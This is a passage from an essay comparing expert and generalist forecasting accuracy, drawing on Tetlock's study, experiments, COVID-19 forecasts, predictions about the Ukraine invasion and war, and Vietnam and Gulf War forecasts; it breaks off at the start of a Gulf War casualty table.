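The study's design may have understated what the experts knew. The economist Bryan Caplan objects that the questions were hard and offered only plausible answers, so an expert got no credit for knowing that growth would not reach a million percent. The experts also had little at stake in the survey and probably didn't build a model for each question. These points help explain why the experts only narrowly beat random guessing, but they are a weaker explanation for why the experts lost to the rule that trends continue, since that rule takes no time to apply.

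### One big theory or many small ones

The better experts differed from the worse ones mainly in how they reasoned. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs" for experts who apply one big theory to everything and "foxes" for those who combine many smaller ideas and are less sure of all of them. The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better than guessing and sometimes better than predicting that trends would continue. The best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variance in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

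Foxes also learned more from surprises. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, determines how much the experts should have changed their minds, given the odds they had stated earlier. Foxes made about 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%.

Specialists had no advantage overall, but among foxes they forecast better than dilettantes. Hedgehogs must therefore have gained nothing from their specialist knowledge, or even forecast worse because of it, perhaps because they used what they knew to defend their theory.

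Averaging each group's forecasts almost eliminated the difference in accuracy between hedgehogs and foxes. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs believe in different big theories, so many of their errors cancel out. A government that consults a single expert should therefore care a good deal about how that expert thinks, but it has less reason to if it can average dozens of experts' forecasts.

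Foxes were worse than other experts at keeping their probabilities consistent. Tetlock asked some of the experts whether Canada would break up, then split the question into many detailed scenarios. Each expert's probabilities for the scenarios should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 across the experts and 2.09 among foxes. Even after the foxes adjusted their figures to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

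### Predicting the results of an experiment

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, ran a cleaner test of expertise because all their forecasters received the same description of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers had pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, earning a point for each pair. The instructions came in 18 versions. For example, one offered a cent per 100 points, another offered a donation to the Red Cross, and another only asked workers to try hard. The forecasters saw the average score for three versions and predicted it for the other 15. To prevent leaks, DellaVigna and Pope did not look at those 15 results until the academic forecasters had answered.

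The table shows how accurately five groups forecast the scores. Errors are in points, and the true scores averaged 1,941. The rank correlation is 1 if a forecaster ranks all 15 versions correctly and 0 if the forecaster's order is unrelated to the true one. A group's crowd forecast is the plain average of its members' forecasts.

| Group | Average individual error | Crowd error | Average individual rank correlation | Crowd rank correlation |
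|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academics | 169 | 93 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 147 economics PhD students | 171 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 160 MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Individual academics' forecasts were much closer to the true scores than those of individual online workers, but the academics ranked the versions no better. A manager could therefore have asked either group which incentive works best, but should have asked the academics how much work it would produce.

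The online workers mostly misjudged the general level of the scores. A quarter of them predicted an average at least 200 points too low. Many also seem to have ignored the results they had been shown. For one question, forecasters predicted the score under a bonus of 4 cents per 100 points, knowing that a 1-cent bonus had produced 2,029 points and a 10-cent bonus 2,175. Any guess between those two figures would have been within 103 points of the true answer, 2,132. The academics missed by 88 points on average and the online workers by 265, so many of the workers must have guessed outside the range. The academics' advantage on that question probably came more from comfort with numbers than from knowledge of motivation. Higher pay for accuracy did not improve the workers' forecasts, and neither did doing the key-pressing task first.

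Averaging helped the non-experts more than the experts. The online workers' averaged forecasts put the 15 versions in very nearly the true order. Theirs was the largest crowd, but they also did better than the academics when DellaVigna and Pope compared random groups of 20, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 against 0.76. Groups of 20 undergraduates missed the true scores by 95 points on average and groups of 20 academics by 99, although individual undergraduates were less accurate than individual academics. DellaVigna and Pope's statistical model suggests that the academics made smaller individual errors but shared more of them, perhaps because they had all misread the literature in the same way. Averaging does not remove shared errors.

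Greater expertise did not help within the academic group either. If anything, full professors were less accurate than assistant professors, and heavily cited researchers were less accurate than others. Academics who had published on the topic of a version predicted its result no better than their colleagues did, and the data rule out a benefit of more than about 5%. The academics had expected the most-cited researchers to do better.

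A short track record identified accurate forecasters better than credentials did. DellaVigna and Pope used each forecaster's accuracy on the 4-cent question, along with signs of effort and confidence, to predict who would do well on the other 14. On those questions, the average forecast of the top-ranked fifth of online workers was off by an average of 73 points, compared with 95 for the average forecast of the academics. The same method did not identify a group of academics who did better than academics in general.

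This is good evidence that selected amateurs can beat experts when both have the same information. But all the forecasts were about one ten-minute task, and most people have some idea how they would respond to a few cents or a polite request.

### Epidemics

Disease forecasting requires more specialized knowledge. In the spring of 2020, Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had its users answer the same questions about COVID-19 as a panel of experts whose forecasts went to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. To keep the comparison fair, Metaculus gave its users only 30 hours to read the questions and submit their final answers.

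Metaculus users were more accurate than the experts on the eight questions that had clear answers when Metaculus published the results. On four of them, forecasters divided their probability among several possible answers, and the users had an average Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0.66 for the experts, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). On the other four, forecasters estimated a number, and the users' median was off by an average of 11.2%, compared with 25.8% for the experts' median.

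Most of the second gap comes from one question about new cases in Georgia, on which the experts were off by 58.4% and the users by 6.5%. Without it, the average errors are 14.9% for the experts and 12.8% for the users, and the experts were closer on two of the remaining three questions, the national and Illinois death counts. The experts also did better on a ninth question, which Metaculus left out because its wording didn't make clear which day's figures counted. With that question included, the average Brier scores are 0.68 for the experts and 0.46 for the users. The amateurs did well, but eight or nine questions about one epidemic over a few weeks are weak evidence about experts in general.

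*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* scored the panel's individual members against an unskilled baseline. On new cases in the coming week, the median expert did worse than the baseline in the first five surveys but better in seven of the next eight. Metaculus joined at the tenth survey, so its comparison with the experts leaves out their poor early forecasts.

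Laypeople did much worse than experts. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020 to predict four figures for the end of that year. The experts were mainly statisticians, mathematical modelers and clinicians, and only 19 were epidemiologists. The experts' median forecast was 30,000 British deaths, compared with 25,000 for laypeople who scored high on a numeracy test and 20,000 for laypeople as a whole. The official count was 75,346.

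The participants also gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure, so a well-calibrated person's ranges would have contained three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, compared with 0.7 for numerate laypeople and 0.5 for all laypeople. Both sides were overconfident, but the experts were considerably less so. The study may somewhat overstate the experts' advantage, because three of the four "true" answers relied on fatality rates estimated by a team at Imperial College London, and people in the field were more likely to know that team's earlier work. The experts' lead was smaller on deaths, which officials counted directly.

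### Skilled forecasters against health professionals

The Metaculus contest used a self-selected crowd, and Recchia and colleagues surveyed the general public. A larger project by Johns Hopkins University and the forecasting company Hypermind included both health professionals and people with a record of good forecasting. Its 562 volunteers made forecasts about 19 diseases between January 2019 and March 2020 (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021, *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*). Just over half worked in public health, and another 15% had other health-related jobs. Hypermind also invited traders who had done well on its prediction market, and 132 took part.

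In one forecasting contest, the skilled forecasters were 3% better than the average of the experts, and experts who were also skilled forecasters did best, according to a Hypermind talk that Leech and Yagudin cite in their article for IFP. They describe the contest as covering 217 forecasting problems, but it had 61 questions with 217 possible answers between them. The 3% comparison was still unpublished when technicalities and colleagues reviewed it in 2022. Leech and Yagudin add that it may understate the forecasters' advantage, because the experts had all volunteered for a forecasting contest and were probably better at forecasting than most of their peers.

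The published leaderboard fits the claim that forecasting skill and health expertise work best together. Only 11 people were both vetted forecasters and health professionals, and two of them finished in the top ten, one in first place. Three of the 121 vetted forecasters without a health background made the top ten, as did five of the roughly 380 other health professionals. These numbers are small, but people with both skills were several times as likely to reach the top ten as people with only one.

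How the researchers combined the forecasts changed accuracy by far more than 3%. On the 54 questions open to everyone, the average participant's Brier score was 0.466, no better than giving every answer the same probability. A plain average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331. A weighted and extremized formula, similar to the Good Judgment Project's, scored 0.245, which was better than any individual's score and 26% better than the plain average. An agency would probably have gained more from using a better formula than from recruiting better people.

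*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, a 2025 study, describes three earlier comparisons of human forecasters with computer models of epidemics, one on influenza and two on COVID-19. People tended to beat the models at predicting cases, while the combined models beat people at predicting COVID-19 deaths. Those results held when the researchers counted only self-described experts. The 2025 study also compares experts with mathematical models, so it adds no direct evidence on how experts compare with skilled generalists.

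### Would a technical field be different?

After reviewing the research, technicalities and colleagues were 99% sure that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% sure that they beat simple models, but much less sure that they beat experts. They argued that the right test compares a crowd of experts with a crowd of skilled forecasters, and the unpublished Hypermind comparison was the only one they could find. In other studies, the experts were too few to produce a good combined forecast or had aims besides accuracy. A year later, Leech and Yagudin suspected that the best forecasters had an advantage of 10% or more over experts without training in probability, but said there was too little data to tell whether the best forecasters beat the best experts.

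Good generalists read what experts publish, so even a clear win for generalists would not show that expertise is useless. A Metaculus user who predicts next week's COVID-19 cases can start from epidemiologists' models and surveillance data. If experts stopped publishing, generalists' forecasts would probably get worse. A contest between the two groups therefore measures what experts can add to public knowledge, which may be very little on a heavily reported subject.

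In a highly technical field, reading what experts publish may not be enough. Leech and Yagudin give the example of research mathematics, where most outsiders would not understand the question. They similarly argue that forecasters must understand how machine learning systems work to predict how the systems' abilities will grow with size. They therefore suggest recruiting machine learning researchers who enjoy forecasting instead of relying on generalists, but give this view a probability of only about 40%.

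The argument is plausible but has two gaps. Forecasters can often predict a trend without understanding its cause, as with Tetlock's extrapolation rule. Experts in a technical field may also share mistaken assumptions, as the academics in DellaVigna and Pope's study seem to have done, and then consulting more of them would not help.

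## Who was right about the invasion of Ukraine and the war that followed?

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, forecasters had to judge whether Russia would attack and how the war would go if it did. American and British officials with secret intelligence predicted the attack, while many specialists working from public sources thought it unlikely. But US officials also expected Ukraine to collapse quickly, as did the Russian leaders who planned the war. Few people were right about both, partly because the reasons for expecting Russia to struggle were also reasons for thinking it wouldn't attack.

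### Would Russia attack?

*Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that US officials said their agencies had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership. By October 2021 their intelligence pointed to a major attack. In December they counted 70,000 Russian troops near the border and believed Russia could assemble up to 175,000 for an offensive early in 2022. They did not say that President Vladimir Putin had decided to attack. The dates they later gave were wrong. They thought 20 January likely, and President Joe Biden told allies that the attack could come on 16 February.

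Outsiders were forecasting the same event in public. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the history of its users' combined forecast. INFER, a platform funded largely by the US government, ran a similar question, now archived as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021). Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, had one from a user called Nick-Nolan. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared several platforms and graded commentators, and its later post *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) covers Insight Prediction, a new real-money market. Two months into the war, 80,000 Hours interviewed the experienced forecasters Clay Graubard and Robert de Neufville. Driedger and Polianskii's *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (2023) is the main survey of the specialists' views.

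| Date | Forecaster | Forecast of an invasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | US intelligence | Russia could attack early in 2022, but Putin is undecided | Gustafson and colleagues |
| Late 2021 | Institute for the Study of War | "Very unlikely" | Driedger and Polianskii |
| 12 December 2021 | Metaculus community | 35% | Metaculus |
| About 1 January 2022 | Clay Graubard | 62% | 80,000 Hours |
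| 18 January | Metaculus community | 52% | Metaculus |
| Late January | Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | The buildup is psychological pressure | Gustafson and colleagues |
| Late January | Head of Germany's foreign intelligence service | Russia is prepared but has not decided | Gustafson and colleagues |
| 31 January | Scott Alexander, author of Astral Codex Ten | 40–50% | Astral Codex Ten |
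| Start of February | Clay Graubard | 88% | 80,000 Hours |
| 2 February | Richard Hanania, commentator | 65% | Astral Codex Ten |
| 12 February | Metaculus community | 65% | Metaculus |
| 14 February | Manifold, a play-money market | 36% | Astral Codex Ten |
| 18 February | President Biden | "Convinced" of an attack within days | Gustafson and colleagues |
| 22 February | Metaculus community | 89% | Metaculus |
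| Eve of the invasion | Insight Prediction | 78% | Astral Codex Ten |
| Eve of the invasion | French military intelligence | Accepts its allies' warning | Gustafson and colleagues |
| 23 February, at closing | Good Judgment Open | 100% | Nick-Nolan |
| Last forecast before closing | INFER | 89% | RAND Forecasting Initiative |

The last two rows deserve little weight. The invasion began on the evening of 23 February in American time zones, and INFER did not settle its question until 28 February, so both figures may include forecasts made after the attack had started. The platforms also asked different questions. INFER counted an invasion only if at least 50,000 uniformed Russian troops entered Ukraine, and it treated the separatist areas of the Donbas, in the east, as Ukrainian territory. Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade new territory.

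Accounts differ on when Metaculus passed 50%. Its own history shows 52% on 18 January, five weeks before the invasion, but Astral Codex Ten quotes 44% for 31 January and 49% for 2 February. The likely reason is that Metaculus published both a community median and a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with better records. Gaia Dempsey of Metaculus, writing around 18 February, put the median at 79% and the weighted figure at 65%. A reader of RomanS's *Predicting a global catastrophe* (2022) also pointed out that the weighted figure had been below 50% when the median was above it. So the median passed 50% in mid-January and the weighted figure did so later, probably in February. The users with the best records were more doubtful than the whole community, and less accurate on this question.

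The Metaculus community scored −6.1 over the life of the question *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021), on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0. It lost slightly more points in the early weeks, when its forecast was below 50%, than it gained from its later confidence. It still did better than Manifold. According to Astral Codex Ten, it also seemed to do better than Good Judgment's superforecasters, though differences in question wording make that comparison uncertain. At Insight Prediction, one large trader had bought most of the "No" shares, and the founder, an American economist who had been teaching in Moscow, admitted he could have corrected the price himself.

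A forecast of 35% in December could have been reasonable. If Putin hadn't yet decided to invade, even someone who knew all his thoughts might have given a probability well below 100%. US intelligence published no probability, so nobody can calculate its Brier score.

The crowds also had intelligence to work with, because the US government was publishing much of what it knew. INFER cited a US intelligence report at the start of its question, and Hanania attributed his success to judging that American intelligence was probably correct. Outsiders could see the troops in commercial satellite images, but much of their task was deciding whether to believe the insiders, whose warnings about Iraqi weapons in 2003 had been wrong.

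Graubard spent eight or nine hours a day toward the end on the question of whether Russia would invade. He first judged what Russia, Ukraine and the West each wanted and what each would give up to get it, then watched for signs of a settlement. He lowered his forecast when Russia and the United States held serious talks in January, and raised it when the talks failed. By 20 or 21 February he put the chance of an invasion at 99%. De Neufville, a superforecaster, had looked at the question only briefly in January and concluded that an invasion made no sense, so it probably wouldn't happen.

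### Why specialists expected Putin to hold back

Most of the specialists reasoned as de Neufville had. Driedger and Polianskii surveyed the most prominent English-language forecasts from late 2021 until the invasion, along with some by Russian experts. The great majority called a full-scale invasion improbable, usually because they thought it would harm Russia far more than it would help. They expected a difficult occupation, harsh sanctions and diplomatic isolation, which would eventually weaken Putin's hold on power. Viktor Mironenko, who ran the center for Ukrainian research at the Russian Academy of Sciences, warned that Ukraine would become another Afghanistan. Driedger and Polianskii had themselves thought an invasion unlikely, for much the same reasons.

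These forecasts were right about the costs but wrong about how Putin saw them. Suppose he values a quick conquest at 10, a long war under heavy sanctions at −10, and leaving Ukraine alone at 0. Attacking is then the better choice on average only if the chance of a quick conquest is above 50%. A specialist who puts that chance at 20% will predict that a rational leader holds back. But the leader acts on his own estimate, and if that is 80%, he attacks.

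Driedger and Polianskii call this misplaced certainty, and they cite Russia's failure to move its foreign reserves out of Western institutions, which froze them right after the invasion. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody could have predicted such sanctions. They also argue that Putin had become more willing to take risks, and they point to Russia's operations in Georgia, Crimea and eastern Ukraine. A leader willing to take risks might attack even if he thinks he has less than a 50% chance of success.

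Both explanations benefit from hindsight. Driedger and Polianskii concede that before the invasion there was much better evidence of Russia's sensitivity to costs than of its leader's misjudgments. They conclude that the better forecasters considered several causes and stated their assumptions, as Tetlock's foxes did. The economist Sergei Guriev, for instance, thought an invasion unlikely but noted that Putin might expect benefits that outsiders couldn't see. That makes his forecast less overconfident, but he still favored the wrong outcome, and because he gave no probability, it is hard to say how much better he did than the others.

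Academics as a whole were less dismissive. In a poll of 362 international relations scholars that opened on 16 December, 56% expected Russia to use force against Ukraine's military or in new parts of the country within a year, 20% did not, and 24% didn't know. But a limited operation in the Donbas would have counted, so answering yes did not mean predicting the full-scale invasion.

### Governments that doubted the warning

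Some governments with their own intelligence agencies made the same mistake as the specialists. French military intelligence followed the Russian buildup closely, according to Gustafson and colleagues, but France's top general said his services had thought that conquering Ukraine "would have a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, who was in Kyiv when the invasion began, had reportedly told the CIA director that it would not happen.

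Gustafson and colleagues describe the French error as mirror imaging, the assumption that an adversary reasons as you do. France and Germany had at least some of the American intelligence, though it isn't clear how much of the underlying evidence they saw, or when. Britain and the Baltic states, which had long been more suspicious of Russia, correctly concluded that Russia would invade. Access to secret intelligence helped only if officials were also prepared to believe that Putin would do something so damaging to Russia.

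Ukraine's government is harder to judge because it had reasons to hide what it believed. Zelensky reportedly told Biden that the Russians were not going to invade. But he was trying to prevent a panic, which officials feared would cost the economy more than $15 billion, and he later said that people would otherwise have fled the country. According to RomanS, Zelensky's adviser Oleksiy Arestovych claimed that the leadership had known the date of the invasion and concealed it, but this conflicts with Zelensky's later statement that he had taken the Russian moves for threats. Ukrainian commanders also expected the main attack in the Donbas and thought the troops north of Kyiv were a diversion, so at least part of the misjudgment was probably real.

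### Would Kyiv fall?

US officials predicted the attack and expected Russia to win its opening phase. They thought Russia could overwhelm Ukraine's army fairly quickly but might struggle to occupy the country afterward. They estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 Russian soldiers would die. By August 2023, with the war still going on, they estimated that 120,000 had died. The secretary of Ukraine's security council remembers hearing before the invasion that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days.

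Georgetown University (2024) reports that Western intelligence expected Kyiv to fall within 48 to 72 hours. Some people who repeat this claim may be confusing two forecasts. According to Gustafson and colleagues, US officials concluded in October 2021 that the *Russians* believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. American analysts themselves thought Kyiv "could easily fall". They were still wrong, but their forecast may have been less specific than people now remember.

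Think tanks and the press made similar predictions. The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* quotes a November 2021 article in which scholars at CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote that Russian forces would probably "overrun Kiev in a matter of hours". On 29 January 2022, The Economist suggested that Russia could drive to Kyiv perhaps as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003.

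The forecasting crowds also expected Kyiv to fall at first. On the first day of the war, Metaculus users gave it up to a 90% chance of falling by 1 April. The figure was 69% on 28 February and 14% on 14 March, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), and it fell to 2% a week later. Kyiv held, so a 90% forecast earned a Brier score of 0.81 and a 69% forecast earned 0.48, both much worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

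The forecast fell on nearly every one of those days. Forecasters may have been slow to accept that the Russian advance was failing, since people who expect a lower number tomorrow should lower it today. But as some of the blog's readers pointed out, the chance that something happens before a deadline should also shrink as the deadline approaches. Suppose that Kyiv had the same chance of falling on each day, if it had held until then. A 69% chance over the 32 days to 1 April implies about 3.6% a day, which gives 48% over the 18 days left on 14 March. On this assumption, the passing of time explains 21 points of the 55-point drop, and new information about the war explains the rest. If forecasters thought the first days were the most dangerous, time explains more.

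The outsiders overestimated Russia's army largely because the experts did. De Neufville told 80,000 Hours that he thought the army was somewhat overrated, but the experts he read mostly expected it to do well, and he didn't know enough to challenge them. Because so many forecasters relied on the same few specialists, averaging their forecasts did not remove the error.

Astral Codex Ten found that commentators who predicted the invasion tended to underestimate Ukrainian resistance, and that those who expected strong resistance tended not to predict the invasion. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued repeatedly that Ukraine would be very hard to conquer, and concluded that Putin was too sensible to try. Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer, predicted the invasion and expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse within a week. Hanania also predicted the invasion, but thought Ukrainians would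 not fight an insurgency, partly because their birth rate was so low. He later admitted that he had expected something like the fall of Kabul in 2021.

Anyone who assumes that Putin is rational and well informed will think an invasion more likely if Ukraine looks easy to conquer. Believing that Ukraine was weak therefore led people to predict the invasion correctly but misjudge the war that followed. To get both right, a forecaster had to expect Putin to make a serious mistake. The blog gave its highest grade to the cybersecurity executive Dmitri Alperovitch for consistently warning of an invasion, but he had said little about how the fighting would go.

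### What the Russian planners expected

No one had better access to private information about the war than Putin and his commanders. They knew the plan and the army that would carry it out, and they had agents inside Ukraine's security service. But Gustafson and colleagues conclude that Putin and his commanders expected to win within days. Their forces had supplies for no more than about four days, limited their bombardment to avoid damaging infrastructure, and packed dress uniforms for a parade.

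Russian intelligence studied Ukrainian public opinion shortly before the invasion and found discontent with the political system. Putin seems to have concluded that Ukrainians would not defend their state. But people who are unhappy with their government may still fight an invader, and the invasion was likely to change the opinions measured in peacetime.

Putin's subordinates had little reason to correct him. At a televised meeting just before the war, he humiliated the head of the foreign intelligence service until the man gave the expected answer. The planning process also provided few checks, because in the Russian system the commander decides and the staff then works out how to carry out the decision. In NATO armies, the staff is supposed to work out what the enemy might do before the commander chooses a plan. According to the investigator Christo Grozev, Putin dismissed more than 150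 intelligence officers in April 2022 for overly optimistic reports on Ukraine.

The Russian leadership could have predicted the invasion with near certainty because it made the decision. Once the fighting began, it no longer controlled the result, which also depended on Ukrainians and their allies.

### Careless experts or an unpredictable war?

The military historians Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien argue in *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), a report for CSIS, that expert analysts grossly overestimated Russia's army and dismissed Ukraine's chances, both with remarkable certainty. The political scientist Peter Rutland writes in The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) that the report drew on 181 publications from think tanks, newspapers and magazines. Most of the analysis came from only ten to twenty people in Washington, who had studied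 Russia's army and its reforms but had done no serious research on Ukraine's army.

In his foreword to the report, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation 4.4* (2024), Hew Strachan says analysts relied too heavily on published counts of troops and weapons. Russia had about 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, but had put only some 175,000 on the border to cover a front of roughly 1,000 kilometers. Counts of equipment also leave out morale and the will to fight. Strachan says Russia never achieved the three-to-one superiority that attackers supposedly need. But Gustafson and colleagues put its advantage north of Kyiv at twelve to one in the opening stages. That attack still failed, so even an accurate count of troops there would have suggested the wrong result.

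Bettina Renz, who studies the Russian military, had already answered an earlier version of the argument, which Cohen and O'Brien made in 2022 articles. In *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), she denies that specialists agreed Russia would win quickly. Several had warned about logistics, command and morale, and the analyst Michael Kofman had written that little could be predicted beyond the opening move. Renz blames politicians and pundits for the exaggerated image of Russia. She argues that they paid little attention to the Russian army before Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and overestimated it afterward, and that a frightening Russia also helped them argue for higher defense spending.

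Renz is less convincing when she says that no individual specialist confidently predicted victory within days or weeks. The CSIS article of November 2021 came close to such a prediction. In *Strange Debacle* (War on the Rocks, 2022), a defense analyst writing about the failure also thought that most defense analysts and Russia experts had expected a quick win. Part of the disagreement is over who counts as an expert. Renz means people who know the language and the region and have a record of research on Russia's army, whereas Cohen and O'Brien cover the wider group that officials and journalists were listening to. Cohen and O'Brien are not Russia specialists, and Rutland reports that critics accuse them of wanting to discredit opponents of full support for Ukraine.

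Renz argues more broadly that better analysis would not have made the outcome predictable. Morale and leadership are hard to measure, their effects depend on the opponent, and chance matters in every war. She is probably right that nobody could have known in January 2022 that Kyiv would hold. But if wars are so hard to predict, forecasters should have given middling probabilities, and by her reasoning it was a mistake to give a 90% chance that Kyiv would fall. Her argument is therefore a better defense of specialists who declined to predict, such as Kofman, than of those who were confident.

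Rutland cites Richard Ned Lebow's finding that the country that started the war lost in 80% of wars since 1945, a base rate that would have given forecasters some reason for caution. It isn't a direct forecast of whether Kyiv would fall, because an attacker can take a capital quickly and still lose the war, as the United States did in Afghanistan. People can also disagree about who lost. By October 2024, Russia had failed to topple Ukraine's government but held 18% of its territory, and Rutland thought historians would call that a Russian victory if the war ended then.

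### Knowing the plan and knowing the result

One explanation for the American record is that secret information can reveal plans and troop positions but not how well people will fight. Before an invasion, officers write down and discuss the plan, and thousands of soldiers have to move, so spies, intercepts and satellites can detect it. In this case the evidence included ammunition stocks and blood supplies near the border. Spies can't learn the result of a battle in advance, because it doesn't exist until the two sides have fought. A stolen plan may even mislead analysts, because it contains the planners' assumptions. American analysts knew that the Russians expected to take Kyiv in three days, which may have made a quick victory seem more plausible.

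The explanation fits the broad pattern, but other causes contributed. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, admitted that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight. Gustafson and colleagues suggest that analysts were overcompensating for Afghanistan, whose army had collapsed six months earlier. They add that documents leaked in 2023 suggest the United States knew more about Russia than about Ukraine. If so, the agencies missed what they did partly because they had chosen to focus on Russia.

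The forecasts also affected the war. Warnings of an attack led Britain and the United States to send anti-tank weapons, which helped Ukraine defend itself. Graubard says Russia's poor performance surprised him less than the scale of Western support, including the intelligence the United States shared once the fighting began. By correctly forecasting the invasion, American officials thus helped to make their forecast of its result wrong. Their pessimism about the result had the opposite effect because, according to Cohen and O'Brien, it limited the military aid Ukraine received before the invasion.

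Western governments also had private information about Ukraine's competence and failed to use it. American, British and Canadian teams had helped to train the Ukrainian army in the eight years before the invasion and had seen how much it improved. Strachan writes in the foreword excerpted by the National Institute for Public Policy that British officials filed the trainers' reports as records of defense cooperation and did not share them at a higher level. The trainers could not have known that Kyiv would hold, but they were insiders with directly relevant knowledge, which the people making the forecasts never consulted.

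## How have military and press forecasts compared in other wars?

American officials, reporters and outside analysts all made dated forecasts about the wars in Vietnam, the Persian Gulf and Afghanistan. The officials were too optimistic about Vietnam and Afghanistan and far too pessimistic about the 1991 Gulf War. The best-known outside forecasts about Vietnam and the Gulf were more accurate, but hardly anyone seems to have foreseen how fast Kabul would fall. The official figures also had different purposes. The military command's 1967 claims about Vietnam were largely a public message, the Pentagon's casualty figures for the Gulf were mainly for planning, and the 2021 estimates for Kabul look like sincere forecasts.

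### Vietnam before the Tet offensive

On 7 August 1967, R. W. Apple Jr. of The New York Times reported from Saigon that the war was a stalemate and that the United States might never win it. On 21 November, General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces in Vietnam, told the National Press Club in Washington that the enemy had been winning in 1965 but was now "certainly losing". Ten weeks later, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked Saigon and 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals in two days.

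Apple was closer to the truth about how the war was going, but he had not predicted an offensive. The attacks surprised much of the press. When the first reports came in, the CBS anchor Walter Cronkite said he had thought the United States was winning. Apple also wrote that the South Vietnamese government would almost certainly crumble within months without American troops. The government lasted two years after the troops left in 1973, though by then it had a much larger army.

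Westmoreland's speech was part of a White House campaign to convince voters that the war was going well, and some of his own officers did not believe the figures behind it. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a history published by the CIA, describes a dispute between the military command and the agency over the size of the enemy's forces. In May 1967 the command counted 292,000, while the CIA told the State Department that the total was probably around 500,000. The command also predicted that the enemy would soon lose soldiers faster than it could replace them, which was harder to defend if the enemy's forces were 200,000 larger.

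Most of the gap consisted of guerrillas and part-time militia. The command argued, defensibly, that nobody could count the militia reliably and that they mattered little in battle. But Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the count, told a CIA analyst in July that he agreed with the 500,000 estimate but had to stay under 300,000. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the lower figure in negotiations, admitted years later that he had never believed it. Robert Komer, a senior civilian on Westmoreland's staff, warned the CIA's negotiator, George Carver, that someone would leak a higher number to the press within hours and cause a "public disaster".

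The CIA gave way in September. The joint estimate of 13 November put enemy forces at no more than 208,000, compared with 285,000 to 305,000 a year earlier. At least part of the apparent decline came from leaving the militia out of the total, an omission explained only in the estimate's text. Eight days later, Westmoreland told reporters that the enemy's strength was steadily declining.

The CIA lost this dispute and so isn't a neutral judge of it, but the historian Edwin Moïse, who has written a book on Tet, also concludes that superiors pressed intelligence officers to compile estimates the officers thought were wrong. He adds that President Lyndon Johnson seems to have known about much of this, and that Tet was a US military victory. Carver later argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the attacks showed that the agreed figures had been about right, but an army can fail to follow up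 for other reasons, including heavy losses.

Some of the official optimism was sincere. In March 1967, Carver told Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, in a private message that there was a "considerably better than even chance" of success within a reasonable time, "say eighteen months". By then, he wrote, only the willfully obtuse would not see that the insurgency was failing. He had no public to reassure in that message, but his forecast was wrong. Within about a year, Johnson had cut back the bombing of North Vietnam and decided not to run for reelection.

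Other insiders came close to predicting Tet. On the day of Westmoreland's speech, the CIA's station in Saigon sent Washington the first of three warnings, based largely on captured documents and interrogations of prisoners. Its analysts expected an all-out offensive that winter or spring, with attacks on cities, and wrote on 8 December that the result would probably decide the direction of the war. HistoryNet reports that the superiors of one of them, Joe Hovey, dismissed his warning as crying wolf. Analysts at headquarters thought that the enemy was too weak for such a gamble and would keep fighting a war of attrition. Carver forwarded the second warning to the White House with a note saying that its assumptions seemed questionable. Like many of the specialists who doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine, the headquarters analysts erred by relying on their own view of what was rational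 for the enemy.

Apple's forecast also came from an insider. Decades later, the former CBS correspondent Murray Fromson revealed that General Frederick Weyand had been the confidential source for his and Apple's stalemate stories, according to USC Annenberg. The dispute between the Times and the military command was therefore partly a disagreement between two American generals, Weyand and Westmoreland. Weyand commanded US forces around Saigon when the offensive came. His analysis of enemy radio traffic had persuaded Westmoreland to bring more troops back to the capital, which probably saved it.

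### Casualties in the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States had to decide whether to drive the Iraqi army out by force. The table compares forecasts of American casualties (dead and wounded) with the actual number. Most of the figures come from the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016). The institute continues the work of Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel who made one of the forecasts.

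| Date | Forecaster | Casualties | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
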